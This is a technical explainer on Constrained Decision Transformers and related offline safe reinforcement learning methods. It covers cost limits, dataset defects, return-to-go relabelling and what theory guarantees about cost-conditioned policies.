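# Constrained Decision Transformers and related offline methods: what they guarantee about safety

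## Learning under constraints from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act over many steps by pursuing a numerical reward. In constrained offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from recordings alone, with no trials of its own, and must also keep its total cost, a numerical measure of unsafe behaviour, under a limit. Researchers want such methods for driving, robotics and medicine, where a half-trained program learning from its own mistakes could hurt someone. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, CDT, a GPT-type neural network that imitates recorded behaviour and takes a permitted cost as one of its inputs. How safe the resulting program is depends on the method, the recordings and the meaning of "safe".

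### The constrained problem

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward $r$ and a separate cost $c$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode of $T$ steps produces a trajectory $\tau$, with total reward $R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ and total cost $C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ stands for the average over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. The aim is to find, among all policies that meet the condition

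$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa ,$$

the one with the highest expected total reward.

The number $\kappa$ is the cost threshold, the largest expected total cost per episode that counts as safe. (Many theoretical papers use a discounted version, in which later rewards and costs count for less.)

A task on which Liu and colleagues tested CDT serves as an example throughout. A simulated car earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost of 1 at each step when it is across a boundary or over a speed limit. With $\kappa=10$, their default, a policy is safe if it averages no more than ten such steps per episode. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but would then have to guess how much speed one boundary crossing is worth. With a CMDP, the designer avoids this guess by setting the limit directly.

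### Recorded data and the policy behind them

In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward, the cost and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced this data. If the data comes from laps driven by five drivers with different temperaments, the behaviour policy is a mixture of their five policies, and the learner usually does not know the proportions.

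The simplest way to use the data is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. Its mistakes can compound over long episodes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), presents a known theorem for the favourable case in which every recorded state is labelled with the best possible action. If the model errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could also collect states by driving and get correct labels for them, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. For 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 40 and 0.2 mistakes, ignoring a constant. They differ because one small error can take the car somewhere none of the drivers went, where the model's accuracy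 is unknown and further errors can follow. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the learned policy meets a different mix of states and actions from the one in its training data.

Cloning also copies the drivers' faults. To improve on the drivers, a learner has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. Some of those alternatives will be out-of-distribution actions, meaning actions the data do not contain for that state. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same growing store of data from a simulated hopping robot, but let only one of them control the robot. The passive agent did much worse in every trial. In another run, they gave the learner a million steps of expert behaviour, and it still drifted towards non-expert actions whose value it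 had overestimated. A learner that can try actions discovers such an error as soon as it acts on it, but one limited to a fixed dataset never gets that correction.

The dangerous error for cost is underestimation, whereas for reward it is overestimation. A learner that maximizes reward among policies that appear to meet the cost limit will tend to select policies whose cost it has underestimated.

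A policy requires less of this guesswork when the dataset has good coverage, meaning that it contains the states and actions the policy would visit. Coverage depends on the policy. For example, a hundred slow laps down the middle of the track give good coverage of a policy that drives the same way, but almost none of a fast one. Some theorems assume coverage of every policy. In *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) object that for safety problems this would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action, which defeats the purpose of working offline. Their theorem needs good coverage only of the policy they want to match or beat. A formal coefficient for this coverage is given later, with the theorems.

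### Why errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward

Suppose the learner is choosing between three policies for the car. The slow one has a reward of 50 and a cost of 2, the brisk one has a reward of 70 and a cost of 8, and the fast one has a reward of 90 and a cost of 12. With a cost limit of $\kappa=10$, the brisk policy is the right choice. If the learner overestimates every reward by 20, it still chooses the brisk policy because the order of the rewards is unchanged. If it underestimates every cost by 3, the fast policy appears to have a cost of 9, so the learner chooses it and exceeds the limit in use. If it overestimates every cost by 3, the brisk policy appears to have a cost of 11, so the learner chooses the slow one.

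Liu and colleagues argue in the CDT paper that a constant bias in the estimates doesn't affect reward maximisation but does affect the cost constraint, because cost is compared with a fixed limit $\kappa$. Many methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight $\lambda$ in the objective $R-\lambda(C-\kappa)$. Training raises $\lambda$ while the estimated cost is above $\kappa$ and lowers it otherwise, so a biased estimate pushes the penalty the wrong way for as long as the bias lasts. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this problem as a main reason for unsafe or overcautious results.

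Reward errors can also mislead the learner if they overstate one policy's reward relative to another's. But if the cost estimates are right, the learner will at worst choose a lower-reward policy that still satisfies the constraints.

In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented DSRL, a collection of recordings from 38 simulated tasks. CPQ, a method that learns an explicit cost estimate, incurred about ten and twelve times the permitted cost on two button-pressing tasks. On the driving tasks, it incurred almost no cost but earned almost no reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute these results to under- and overestimated costs, which is plausible, though the scores alone cannot establish it.

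### What a safety guarantee can mean

A car that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth meets an average cost limit of 10, but this does not establish that the car is safe. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish seven kinds of constraint, four of which matter most here.

| Constraint | Condition | Meaning for the car |
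|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa$ | At most ten violations per episode on average |
| Chance constraint | $P(\text{any violation in an episode})\le p$ | At most a share $p$ of episodes contain a violation |
| Almost-sure total cost | $P(C(\tau)\le\kappa)=1$ | No episode has more than ten violations |
| Almost-sure, every step | $P(c_t\le\xi)=1$ for every $t$ | With $\xi=0$, no violation at any step |

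Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give a tiny example that separates the expected total from the almost-sure total. There is one state and two actions. Going left earns reward, does one unit of damage and leads back to the same state; going right ends the episode. A policy that goes left with a fixed probability of 10/11 does ten units of damage on average, so it satisfies an expected limit of ten. Yet $(10/11)^{11}$, or about 35%, of its episodes go over ten. The only fixed-probability policy that never does so always goes right, and earns the least. The best policy under the almost-sure limit goes left exactly ten times and then right, for which it has to keep count of the damage so far. (CDT takes a running count of this sort as an input, though that alone does not force the policy to respect it.)

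A strict enough limit on expected cost can imply a chance constraint. The probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations, so an expected number of 0.05 means that at most 5% of episodes contain one. With $\kappa=10$, the same inequality gives no information. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable expected-cost problem can imply the probabilistic constraint without being equivalent to it. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this stricter target.

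Other recent methods assess safety state by state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as feasible if some policy starting there can satisfy the constraint at every later step. For example, a car at full speed just short of a boundary has not yet violated the constraint, but its state is infeasible if no steering or braking can keep it inside. The method pursues reward in states it estimates to be feasible and tries to reduce violations elsewhere. Although the definition is exact, the method classifies states using a model fitted to the dataset, so the classifications are open to the same extrapolation errors as any other estimate.

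A guarantee can also be absolute, meaning that cost stays below $\kappa$, or relative, meaning that the learned policy is no worse than some reference policy, often the behaviour policy, in reward and in cost. The relative kind is usually called safe policy improvement. Wei and colleagues prove a relative guarantee and motivate it with recordings from an expert human driver who obeys the traffic laws. Being no less safe than such a driver is a useful guarantee. But if the recorded drivers averaged 30 violations per episode, a policy with 30 violations would satisfy the relative guarantee while committing three times the limit of ten.

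Then there is the amount of data. Some results hold only in the limit of infinite data. Finite-sample results typically have the form: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ recorded samples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa+\text{error}(n,\delta).$$

Wei and colleagues' theorem uses the reference policy as its benchmark. The error term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times the data. $\delta$ is the probability of drawing an unrepresentative dataset, not the share of episodes that go wrong, so a policy can satisfy the inequality with near certainty and still have a bad episode every day.

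A good benchmark score measures only how a policy performed in a finite number of simulated episodes. It does not establish that the policy is at least as safe as the one that generated the data, or that it is safe in absolute terms, and those two claims are also separate from each other.

### How the recordings can be poor

The most obvious defect is a dataset of mostly unsafe trajectories. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, call a dataset tempting if the policy that produced it earns more reward than the best safe policy could, which it can only do by breaking the limit. The standard cure for distribution shift, keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, makes matters worse here because it pulls the car back towards reckless driving. (With overcautious drivers the same pull costs reward instead.)

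If a dataset contains enough safe trajectories among the unsafe ones, a learner can pick them out. The simplest method, BC-Safe, applies behaviour cloning to only the trajectories whose cost is within the limit. On the DSRL tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a set of robot simulations, cloning all trajectories gave an average cost of 2.30 times the limit. BC-Safe reduced this to 0.60 times the limit, while reward fell from 0.34 to 0.27 on a scale from the lowest to the highest return observed for each task.

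Selection fails when the data contain no safe behaviour in the situations that matter. Yao and colleagues gave more weight to recordings with high reward and low cost. This worked on a dataset with comprehensive coverage but did poorly on a "tempting" one, which lacked the necessary data. If every recorded driver took a bend too fast, no weighting scheme can produce a recording of one braking in time. The learner must then extrapolate, or stitch together pieces of different trajectories that may not fit.

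Lucky trajectories cause a different problem because they look like the best data available. Suppose a driving style crosses the boundary 50 times in nine episodes out of ten and, because of a favourable starting position, never in the tenth. A learner that keeps only the zero-cost episodes will copy this style and then average 45 violations per episode. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the CDT paper. Their analysis assumes a clean and reproducible dataset, in which a policy can reliably reproduce any recorded trajectory, and their implementation filters out outliers. Mislabelling has a similar effect. DSRL includes a tool that simulates it by relabelling high-cost trajectories as low-cost and raising their reward.

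Finally, the data may contain too few examples of one kind, such as unsafe ones. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot operators who stop a run whenever the robot nears an obstacle. The recording ends in a state with no cost, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision a moment later. A learner that treats all such data as equally safe cannot identify where the danger begins.

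### Measuring reward and cost

Papers in this field report two figures. Normalised reward places a policy's average return $R_\pi$ between a minimum and a maximum:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=100\times\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

Normalised cost is the measured episode cost divided by the threshold $\kappa$, and a value above 1 means the policy is unsafe. A car averaging 8.3 violations against a limit of 10 scores 0.83. A small constant in the formula prevents division by zero when $\kappa=0$. The usual ranking puts any safe policy above any unsafe one, then orders safe policies from highest to lowest reward and unsafe ones from lowest to highest cost.

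The CDT paper takes $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ from the dataset, whereas DSRL fixes them for each task and reports its scores without the factor of 100, so rewards from the two papers are not directly comparable. The CDT paper averages its results over 20 episodes and three random seeds, and DSRL also averages over three different thresholds. A method with normalised costs of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.9 at those thresholds would score 0.97 and count as safe, even though its cost is nearly twice the limit at one of them.

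*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two direct remedies for distribution shift, which are keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy and learning deliberately low estimates of future reward. Methods that must also respect a cost limit adapt these ideas in several ways, three of which are relevant here. Conditioned sequence models, including CDT, imitate the recorded data while taking a desired reward and a permitted cost as inputs. Trust-region methods limit how far a single update may move the policy from an earlier one. Methods with cautious cost estimates treat unfamiliar actions as more costly than the data suggest, which discourages the learner from choosing them.

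## How the Constrained Decision Transformer is trained and used

CDT builds on the Decision Transformer, an offline reinforcement learning method with no cost limit. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats a recorded trajectory as a sequence that a network can learn to continue, much as a language model continues a sentence. CDT keeps most of this design and adds a second target, for cost.

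### The Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer reads each trajectory as a sequence of three repeating elements,

$$R_1,s_1,a_1,\;R_2,s_2,a_2,\;\dots\qquad\text{with}\qquad R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i .$$

$R_t$ is the return-to-go, the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode. In a finished recording, it is the episode's total reward minus the reward earned before step $t$. If a car earned 80 in total and had earned 30 by the halfway point, its return-to-go there was 50.

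A learned layer turns each element into a vector, called a token. The network is a GPT-style transformer, which weighs earlier tokens against each other to predict what comes next. It receives the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens, and predicts the action at each state. A mask hides all tokens after that state, including the action to be predicted. Training minimises the error between predicted and recorded actions, as in behaviour cloning.

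This method differs from ordinary cloning by adding the return-to-go as an input. A model that clones five drivers from the state alone learns a blend of all five. If it also receives the return-to-go, it can learn that drivers with a return of 50 still to come acted differently in this state from drivers with 20. After training, the user supplies a high return-to-go and the model produces the actions that went with high values in the data.

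Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with cloning only the top 10% of the data, ranked by episode return, to see how far it goes beyond copying the best recordings. On simulated robots, where data was plentiful, the two were about equal, with average scores of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for cloning. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the available recordings, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and cloning scored 28.5. So the method can resemble selective cloning, but it also learns from the recordings that selective cloning discards, which matters more when data is scarce.

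The Decision Transformer also works without the pessimism that other offline methods need. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is because it never optimises against a learned value estimate, and so cannot exploit that estimate's errors. This is attractive when there is a cost limit, because underestimating cost can lead a policy to exceed the limit.

### Cost as a second input

CDT adds the cost-to-go, $C_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}c_i$, to every step, so each step has four tokens. In Liu and colleagues' example, setting $R_t=80$ and $C_t=10$ means the agent should collect 80 more reward with at most 10 more cost. The model is small, with three layers and a context of $K=10$ steps, and they used the same settings on all five tasks.

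The Constrained Decision Transformer paper reports that the extra token alone did not make the policy safe, so the method makes two further changes, one to the policy's output and loss and the other to the training data.

The Decision Transformer outputs a single action for continuous control. CDT outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean and a spread that both depend on the input, and samples from it. Writing $o$ for the input tokens and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the training problem is

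$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)-\lambda H[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)]\big].$$

The first term is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded action. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how strongly training rewards that spread. This $\lambda$ is not the Lagrange multiplier introduced earlier and does not respond to cost. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats decision transformers as maximum-likelihood estimation with a regularising penalty.

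The effect of the entropy term is easy to work out for a one-dimensional action. Take all the recorded actions that share one input, and let $V$ be their mean squared distance from the policy's mean $\mu$. Leaving out constants, the loss for a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$(1-\lambda)\ln\sigma+\frac{V}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For $\lambda<1$, the best $\mu$ is the average recorded action, and the best variance is $\sigma^2=V/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the policy has the same mean as under cloning and a variance about 11% larger. In this simple case, the entropy term makes the policy more random but does not steer it towards safer actions.

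The Gaussian output comes from *Online Decision Transformer* (2022), in which the model keeps learning by trial and error after offline training. That method sets a lower bound on the policy's entropy, since a policy that never varies its actions cannot explore. CDT instead gives the entropy term a fixed weight in the training loss. Liu and colleagues hope that this term will reduce overfitting, and they mention that it might also help if the model is later trained online.

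### Why random actions might be safer

Liu and colleagues also argue that a random policy is safer when the model misjudges an action missing from the data. Their example has one state and three actions.

| Action | Reward | Cost | In the data? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| $a_2$ | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| $a_3$ | 3 | 10 | No |

A learner might wrongly infer from the first two rows that $a_3$ is both the most rewarding action and a safe one. A deterministic policy would then always choose $a_3$ and incur a cost of 10. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their reward would choose $a_3$ half the time, for an expected cost of 5.

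The example's arithmetic is right, but its conclusion depends on the learner preferring the dangerous action. If the learner had preferred $a_2$, the deterministic policy would have had zero cost and the proportional one would still have had an expected cost of 5. The example also assumes the proportional rule, whereas CDT's loss fits a Gaussian to recorded actions. When $\kappa=10$, an expected cost of 5 from a single decision is half the allowance for the whole episode. Liu and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture, although a deterministic version of CDT had a higher average cost in their tests.

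A Gaussian can also create a new hazard. Suppose that, with the same targets and recent history, half the drivers steer left around an obstacle ($-1$) and half steer right ($+1$). The best-fitting Gaussian has its mean at 0, which is straight toward the obstacle.

A longer history might show which driver the model is following. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason the original Decision Transformer did much worse on Atari with a single step of context, which cut its Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9. History seems to matter less for CDT, at least on one task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, trained CDT with $K=1$ and $K=10$ on a task in which a car drives in a circle, and found little difference at three cost limits. They conclude that the attention mechanism makes poor use of past steps. Another possible reason is that the two running targets already summarise the car's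 accumulated reward and cost, the part of the past that matters most here.

### Frontiers of a dataset

The change to the training data relies on a way of describing what a dataset contains. For a dataset $\mathcal{T}$ and a cost $\kappa$, Liu and colleagues define three functions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PF}(\kappa,\mathcal{T})&=\max\{R(\tau):\tau\in\mathcal{T},\;C(\tau)\le\kappa\},\\
\mathrm{IPF}(\kappa,\mathcal{T})&=\max\{R(\tau):\tau\in\mathcal{T},\;C(\tau)\ge\kappa\},\\
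\mathrm{RF}(\kappa,\mathcal{T})&=\max\{R(\tau):\tau\in\mathcal{T},\;C(\tau)=\kappa\}.
\end{aligned}$$

For a given cost limit, the Pareto frontier (PF) is the highest reward in any recording whose cost is at or below the limit. The inverse Pareto frontier (IPF) is the highest reward in any recording whose cost is at or above it. The reward frontier (RF) is the highest reward in any recording whose cost equals the limit, so it exists only for costs that occur in the data.

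A dataset is $\epsilon$-reducible with respect to $\kappa$ if $\mathrm{PF}(\kappa,\mathcal{T})=\mathrm{IPF}(\kappa,\mathcal{T})+\epsilon$. For example, if three recordings have (reward, cost) of (60, 5), (80, 9) and (100, 30), and the cost limit is $\kappa=12$, the best safe recording earns 80 and the best unsafe one earns 100, so $\epsilon=-20$. A learner that only maximizes reward will copy the unsafe recording. If the unsafe recording had earned only 70, $\epsilon$ would be $+10$, and the same learner would copy the best safe recording. The term "reducible" comes from this second case, in which the constrained problem reduces to an ordinary one.

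Liu and colleagues conjecture that, within one task, a smaller $\epsilon$ makes the best policy harder to find. Their experiments support this, but they have no proof. They also warn against comparing $\epsilon$ between tasks. At a limit of 10, $\epsilon$ was negative in all five of their datasets, ranging from $-0.005$ to $-0.281$ as a fraction of the dataset's highest return, so the recording with the highest return in each dataset was unsafe.

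$\epsilon$ is related to the "tempting" datasets described earlier, but temptation concerns the average results of policies, whereas $\epsilon$ concerns single trajectories. One lucky trajectory can therefore distort it. Adding one with reward 98 and cost 0 to the example would raise $\epsilon$ from $-20$ to $-2$ and make the problem look much easier, even if no policy could reliably earn 98 safely. This is why the analysis needs the earlier assumption of clean, reproducible data. According to the paper, $\epsilon$ may be a poor guide for noisy data or highly random environments.

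### Relabelled trajectories

A CDT user can enter any two targets, including a pair that no recording achieved, such as a reward of 95 and a cost of 12 in the example above. The model could imitate the (100, 30) recording, which is close in reward, or the (80, 9) recording, which is close in cost, and nothing in the loss favours the safe one.

CDT deals with this by adding examples in which the safe choice is the right answer. For each new example, the algorithm does the following:

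1. It draws a cost target uniformly between the lowest and highest total costs in the dataset, here 5 and 30. Suppose it draws 12.
2. It draws a reward target uniformly between the reward frontier at that cost and a preset maximum. Suppose it draws 95.
3. It finds the recording with the highest reward among those that cost at most 12, which is (80, 9).
4. It copies that recording, adds $95-80=15$ to every return-to-go and $12-9=3$ to every cost-to-go, and puts the copy in the training set. The states and actions stay the same.

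(Step 2 has a small gap as published. No recording in the example costs exactly 12, so the reward frontier has no value there and an implementation needs a substitute. The Pareto frontier would do, and its value at 12 is 80.)

Suppose the driver in the (80, 9) recording had earned 30 at a cost of 4 by halfway. The labels then change as follows.

| Moment | Return-to-go, before | Return-to-go, after | Cost-to-go, before | Cost-to-go, after |
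|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 80 | 95 | 9 | 12 |
| Halfway | 50 | 65 | 5 | 8 |
| End | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

Adding a constant to every step matches what happens in use. If a user sets targets of 95 for reward and 12 for cost, and the car drives exactly as in this recording, 65 and 8 will be left at halfway, because CDT subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred so far. The relabelled copy pairs those same numbers with the right actions. At the end, 15 of the reward target remains unmet, so the model learns that missing the reward target is acceptable in this situation.

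Liu, Li and colleagues object that CDT takes the reward and cost targets side by side, with no mechanism for putting the constraint ahead of reward. This is true of the architecture, but relabelling gives the network training examples that prioritise cost. That priority holds only as far as the network generalises from those examples. Without relabelling, CDT's cost rose above the limit on all five tasks.

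Relabelling adds no new behaviour, since every copied action comes from a recording. The sampled cost target never falls below the lowest total cost in the data, so in the example, no episode, original or relabelled, begins with a cost-to-go below 5. The training data includes lower values late in an episode, when a driver has already incurred most of the cost, but it has no example of a whole lap driven with a cost of 2, so a user who sets the limit at 2 is relying on extrapolation.

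Step 3 is especially vulnerable to lucky recordings because it looks for the highest reward at a low cost. One such recording could be used as the example for a large share of the infeasible targets. Liu and colleagues use two countermeasures. First, they choose at random among recordings near the safe frontier point, with probability inversely proportional to the distance from that point plus a constant. If the constant is 1 and three candidates lie at distances of 0, 1 and 4, their probabilities are about 59%, 29% and 12%. Second, they divide the plane of reward and cost into a grid and delete recordings from nearly empty cells. In their illustration, this also deleted some normal trajectories, and it could presumably delete recordings of a rare driver who really is both fast and careful. Liu and colleagues concede that relabelling may still fail on extremely noisy data.

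### Running the trained policy

To use CDT, someone first chooses a reward target $R_1$ and a cost target $C_1$. The model receives these and the starting state, and samples an action. The car executes it, and the program reads off the next state, the reward and the cost, and updates the targets:

$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t,\qquad C_{t+1}=C_t-c_t .$$

The program adds the new values to the input sequence, keeps only the last $K$ steps, and repeats the cycle until the episode ends. *CORMA* (2026), a method for handling several constraints, describes CDT's procedure in the same way.

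Suppose the targets are a reward of 80 and 10 violations. If the car earns 0.5 on the first step without a violation, the targets become 79.5 and 10. If it has earned 30 and committed four violations by halfway, they are 50 and 6.

CDT must measure both reward and cost at every step while the policy is in use, which Liu and colleagues list among its limitations. A policy that depends only on the current state needs these measurements only during training. If the car has committed seven violations by halfway but its sensors detected only four, the model receives a cost-to-go of 6 instead of 3, and nothing later in the episode corrects the error. The problem could be worse in medicine, where a treatment's harm may not appear until long after the next decision.

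The published procedure also has no special rule for an exhausted allowance and keeps sampling actions as before. With an allowance of ten violations, the tenth brings the cost-to-go to 0 and an eleventh brings it to $-1$. Recorded costs-to-go are never negative, and relabelling only raises them, so the network has no training examples with a negative cost-to-go.

The user can change the limit without retraining. For example, setting $C_1=20$ instead of 10 gives a more permissive policy from the same network. Methods that use a Lagrange multiplier normally fix the limit $\kappa$ before training and adjust the multiplier to it, so a new limit requires retraining. Liu and colleagues present this flexibility as one of CDT's main advantages, and it is useful to an operator whose safety requirements vary from place to place.

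Choosing the reward target is less straightforward. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, the user can set it very high. In CDT, a high reward target can conflict with the cost target, and relabelling is meant to address this. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that the model does not check whether a pair of targets is feasible, and that combining an ambitious reward target with a strict cost target can degrade the policy. The CDT paper acknowledges that improper targets can still hurt performance. *Safe-CDT*, a later method, adjusts the targets during deployment because fixed targets become brittle when the environment changes. For instance, a reward and cost that were achievable together on a dry track may not be on a wet one.

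### Imitation in place of constrained optimisation

None of these steps solves the constrained problem that defines a CMDP. The threshold $\kappa$ does not appear in CDT's loss, and training never estimates the learned policy's expected cost or penalises the policy for exceeding a limit. This avoids the biased cost estimate that causes errors in Lagrangian methods, but it also means that a low training loss is no evidence that the policy satisfies $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa$.

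Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what CDT would learn with unlimited data and a network that could represent any policy. Write $\pi_\beta$ for the behaviour policy and $F$ for the pair of targets at state $s$. Leaving aside the entropy term and relabelling, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{CDT}}(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(F\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(F\mid s)} .$$

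Here $P_\beta(F\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the recorded drivers finish with exactly the remaining reward and cost in $F$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The ideal CDT is therefore the behaviour policy reweighted towards actions that tended to lead to the target reward and cost, so it never takes an action that the recorded drivers would not have taken.

For example, suppose that on entering a bend the drivers brake 40% of the time and otherwise hold their speed. The targets are 50 more reward and 5 more cost. Half of the braking runs end with exactly those totals, and so do a tenth of the others. The ideal CDT then brakes with probability

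$$\frac{0.4\times0.5}{0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.1}\approx 0.77 .$$

Suppose that the other half of the braking runs earned 55 more reward at a cost of only 1. Those runs have better reward and cost, but they add nothing to the weight on braking because they miss the targets. This is the basis of Bai and colleagues' main criticism, that likelihood training treats both numbers as values to match, when the goal in a CMDP is to maximise reward while limiting cost. Relabelling corrects this only for reward targets above the frontier, so it does not teach the model to improve on a modest target that is already feasible.

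Imitating whole trajectories also makes it hard to combine the good parts of different ones, which researchers call stitching. Suppose the (100, 30) driver earned 50 with no violations in the first half of the lap and 50 with 30 violations in the second. The (60, 5) driver earned 15 with 5 violations in the first half and 45 with none in the second, and both passed through the same state at halfway. Combining the fast driver's first half with the slow driver's second half would earn 95 with no violations. A method that judges an action by the state it leads to can in principle discover this combination, but CDT labels the fast driver's clean first half with the 30 violations that came afterwards. Relabelling can even teach the wrong behaviour, since it pairs a target of 95 reward and 5 violations with the slow driver's whole lap as the example to imitate.

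*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls stitching "the central limitation" of the Decision Transformer approach. There is some evidence against this, since a model that Chen and colleagues trained on random walks through a small graph produced shortest paths. But that model generated the highest possible return at each node before choosing an action. CDT updates its original targets by subtraction and does not re-estimate what is achievable from the state it has reached.

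Liu and colleagues write that CDT "lacks rigorous theoretical guarantees for safety." They also list the transformer's greater demand for computing power and the difficulty of achieving zero violations as limitations. In the DSRL paper, Liu and colleagues add that CDT struggles with complex tasks in highly random environments. CDT relies mostly on a driver's final reward and cost to learn which actions were good, and these are less reliable signs when they depend partly on chance.

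## What theory says about policies conditioned on a target cost

CDT works only if imitating the drivers in recordings with a given reward and cost produces that reward and cost again. Researchers have studied this question mostly for reward alone, in work on return-conditioned supervised learning, a term for any method that learns to predict actions from a state and a target return. Some of their results also apply to cost, though not always in the direction that safety requires.

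### Conditioning on luck

Suppose each episode is a single choice between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble always gives a reward of 10, and its cost is 0 with probability 0.1 and 20 otherwise. The safe action gives a reward of 4 at a cost of 0. The cost threshold is 10, and the drivers in the data gambled half the time.

A user who wants a high reward and no violations enters the targets (10, 0). One recording in twenty has exactly this result, and all of those recordings are lucky gambles. In the formula for the ideal CDT, the probability of finishing with (10, 0) is 0.1 after gambling and 0 after the safe action, so the policy gambles every time. Its expected cost is $0.9\times20=18$, nearly twice the threshold, while the drivers who produced the data had an expected cost of 9, which is within the threshold. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited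 amount.

Relabelling does not help either, because it copies the recording with the highest reward at or below a cost target, and for every cost target below 20 that recording is a lucky gamble. CDT's outlier filter does not remove the lucky gambles, because it deletes recordings from nearly empty regions, and these make up a twentieth of the dataset at a single point.

The reward target causes the harm here. A policy conditioned on zero cost alone would give the gamble a weight of $0.5\times0.1=0.05$ and the safe action a weight of 0.5. It would gamble in one episode out of eleven, at an expected cost of about 1.6. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses conditioning on success as a way of improving on the policy behind the data, and conditioning on zero cost does improve on the drivers' policy in this example. The size of the improvement depends on how often the drivers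 gambled. If they had gambled 99% of the time, conditioning on zero cost would lower the expected cost only from 17.8 to 16.3.

If a user instead asks for (4, 0), the ideal CDT always chooses the safe action, which is not optimal. The best policy under an expected-cost limit of 10 gambles with probability 5/9 and earns an expected reward of about 7.3. No pair of targets in the data produces that mixture.

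*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes the same problem for reward. In its example, the data contain three actions in equal proportions. One always gives a reward of 1, and a second sometimes gives 1 but averages $-2.5$. One third of the episodes with a reward of 1 used the second action, so a policy that imitates those episodes gets an average reward of $\tfrac23\times1-\tfrac13\times2.5\approx-0.17$. A trained Decision Transformer scored $-0.02$ on this task. A method that estimates the value of each action scored 1, the best possible.

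Paster and colleagues also prove exactly which targets an ideal conditioned policy can reliably reach. Let $I(\tau)$ be any summary of a trajectory, such as its total reward, and let $z$ be a target value that occurs in the data. The policy reliably achieves $z$ if and only if, at every step,

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z).$$

Knowing that a recording hit the target must not change the probabilities of the environment's random outcomes. The gamble violates this condition because its probability of zero cost is 0.1 overall but 1 among the recordings that hit (10, 0). Because $I$ can be any summary, the theorem should also apply to a reward-cost pair, provided the states show the costs.

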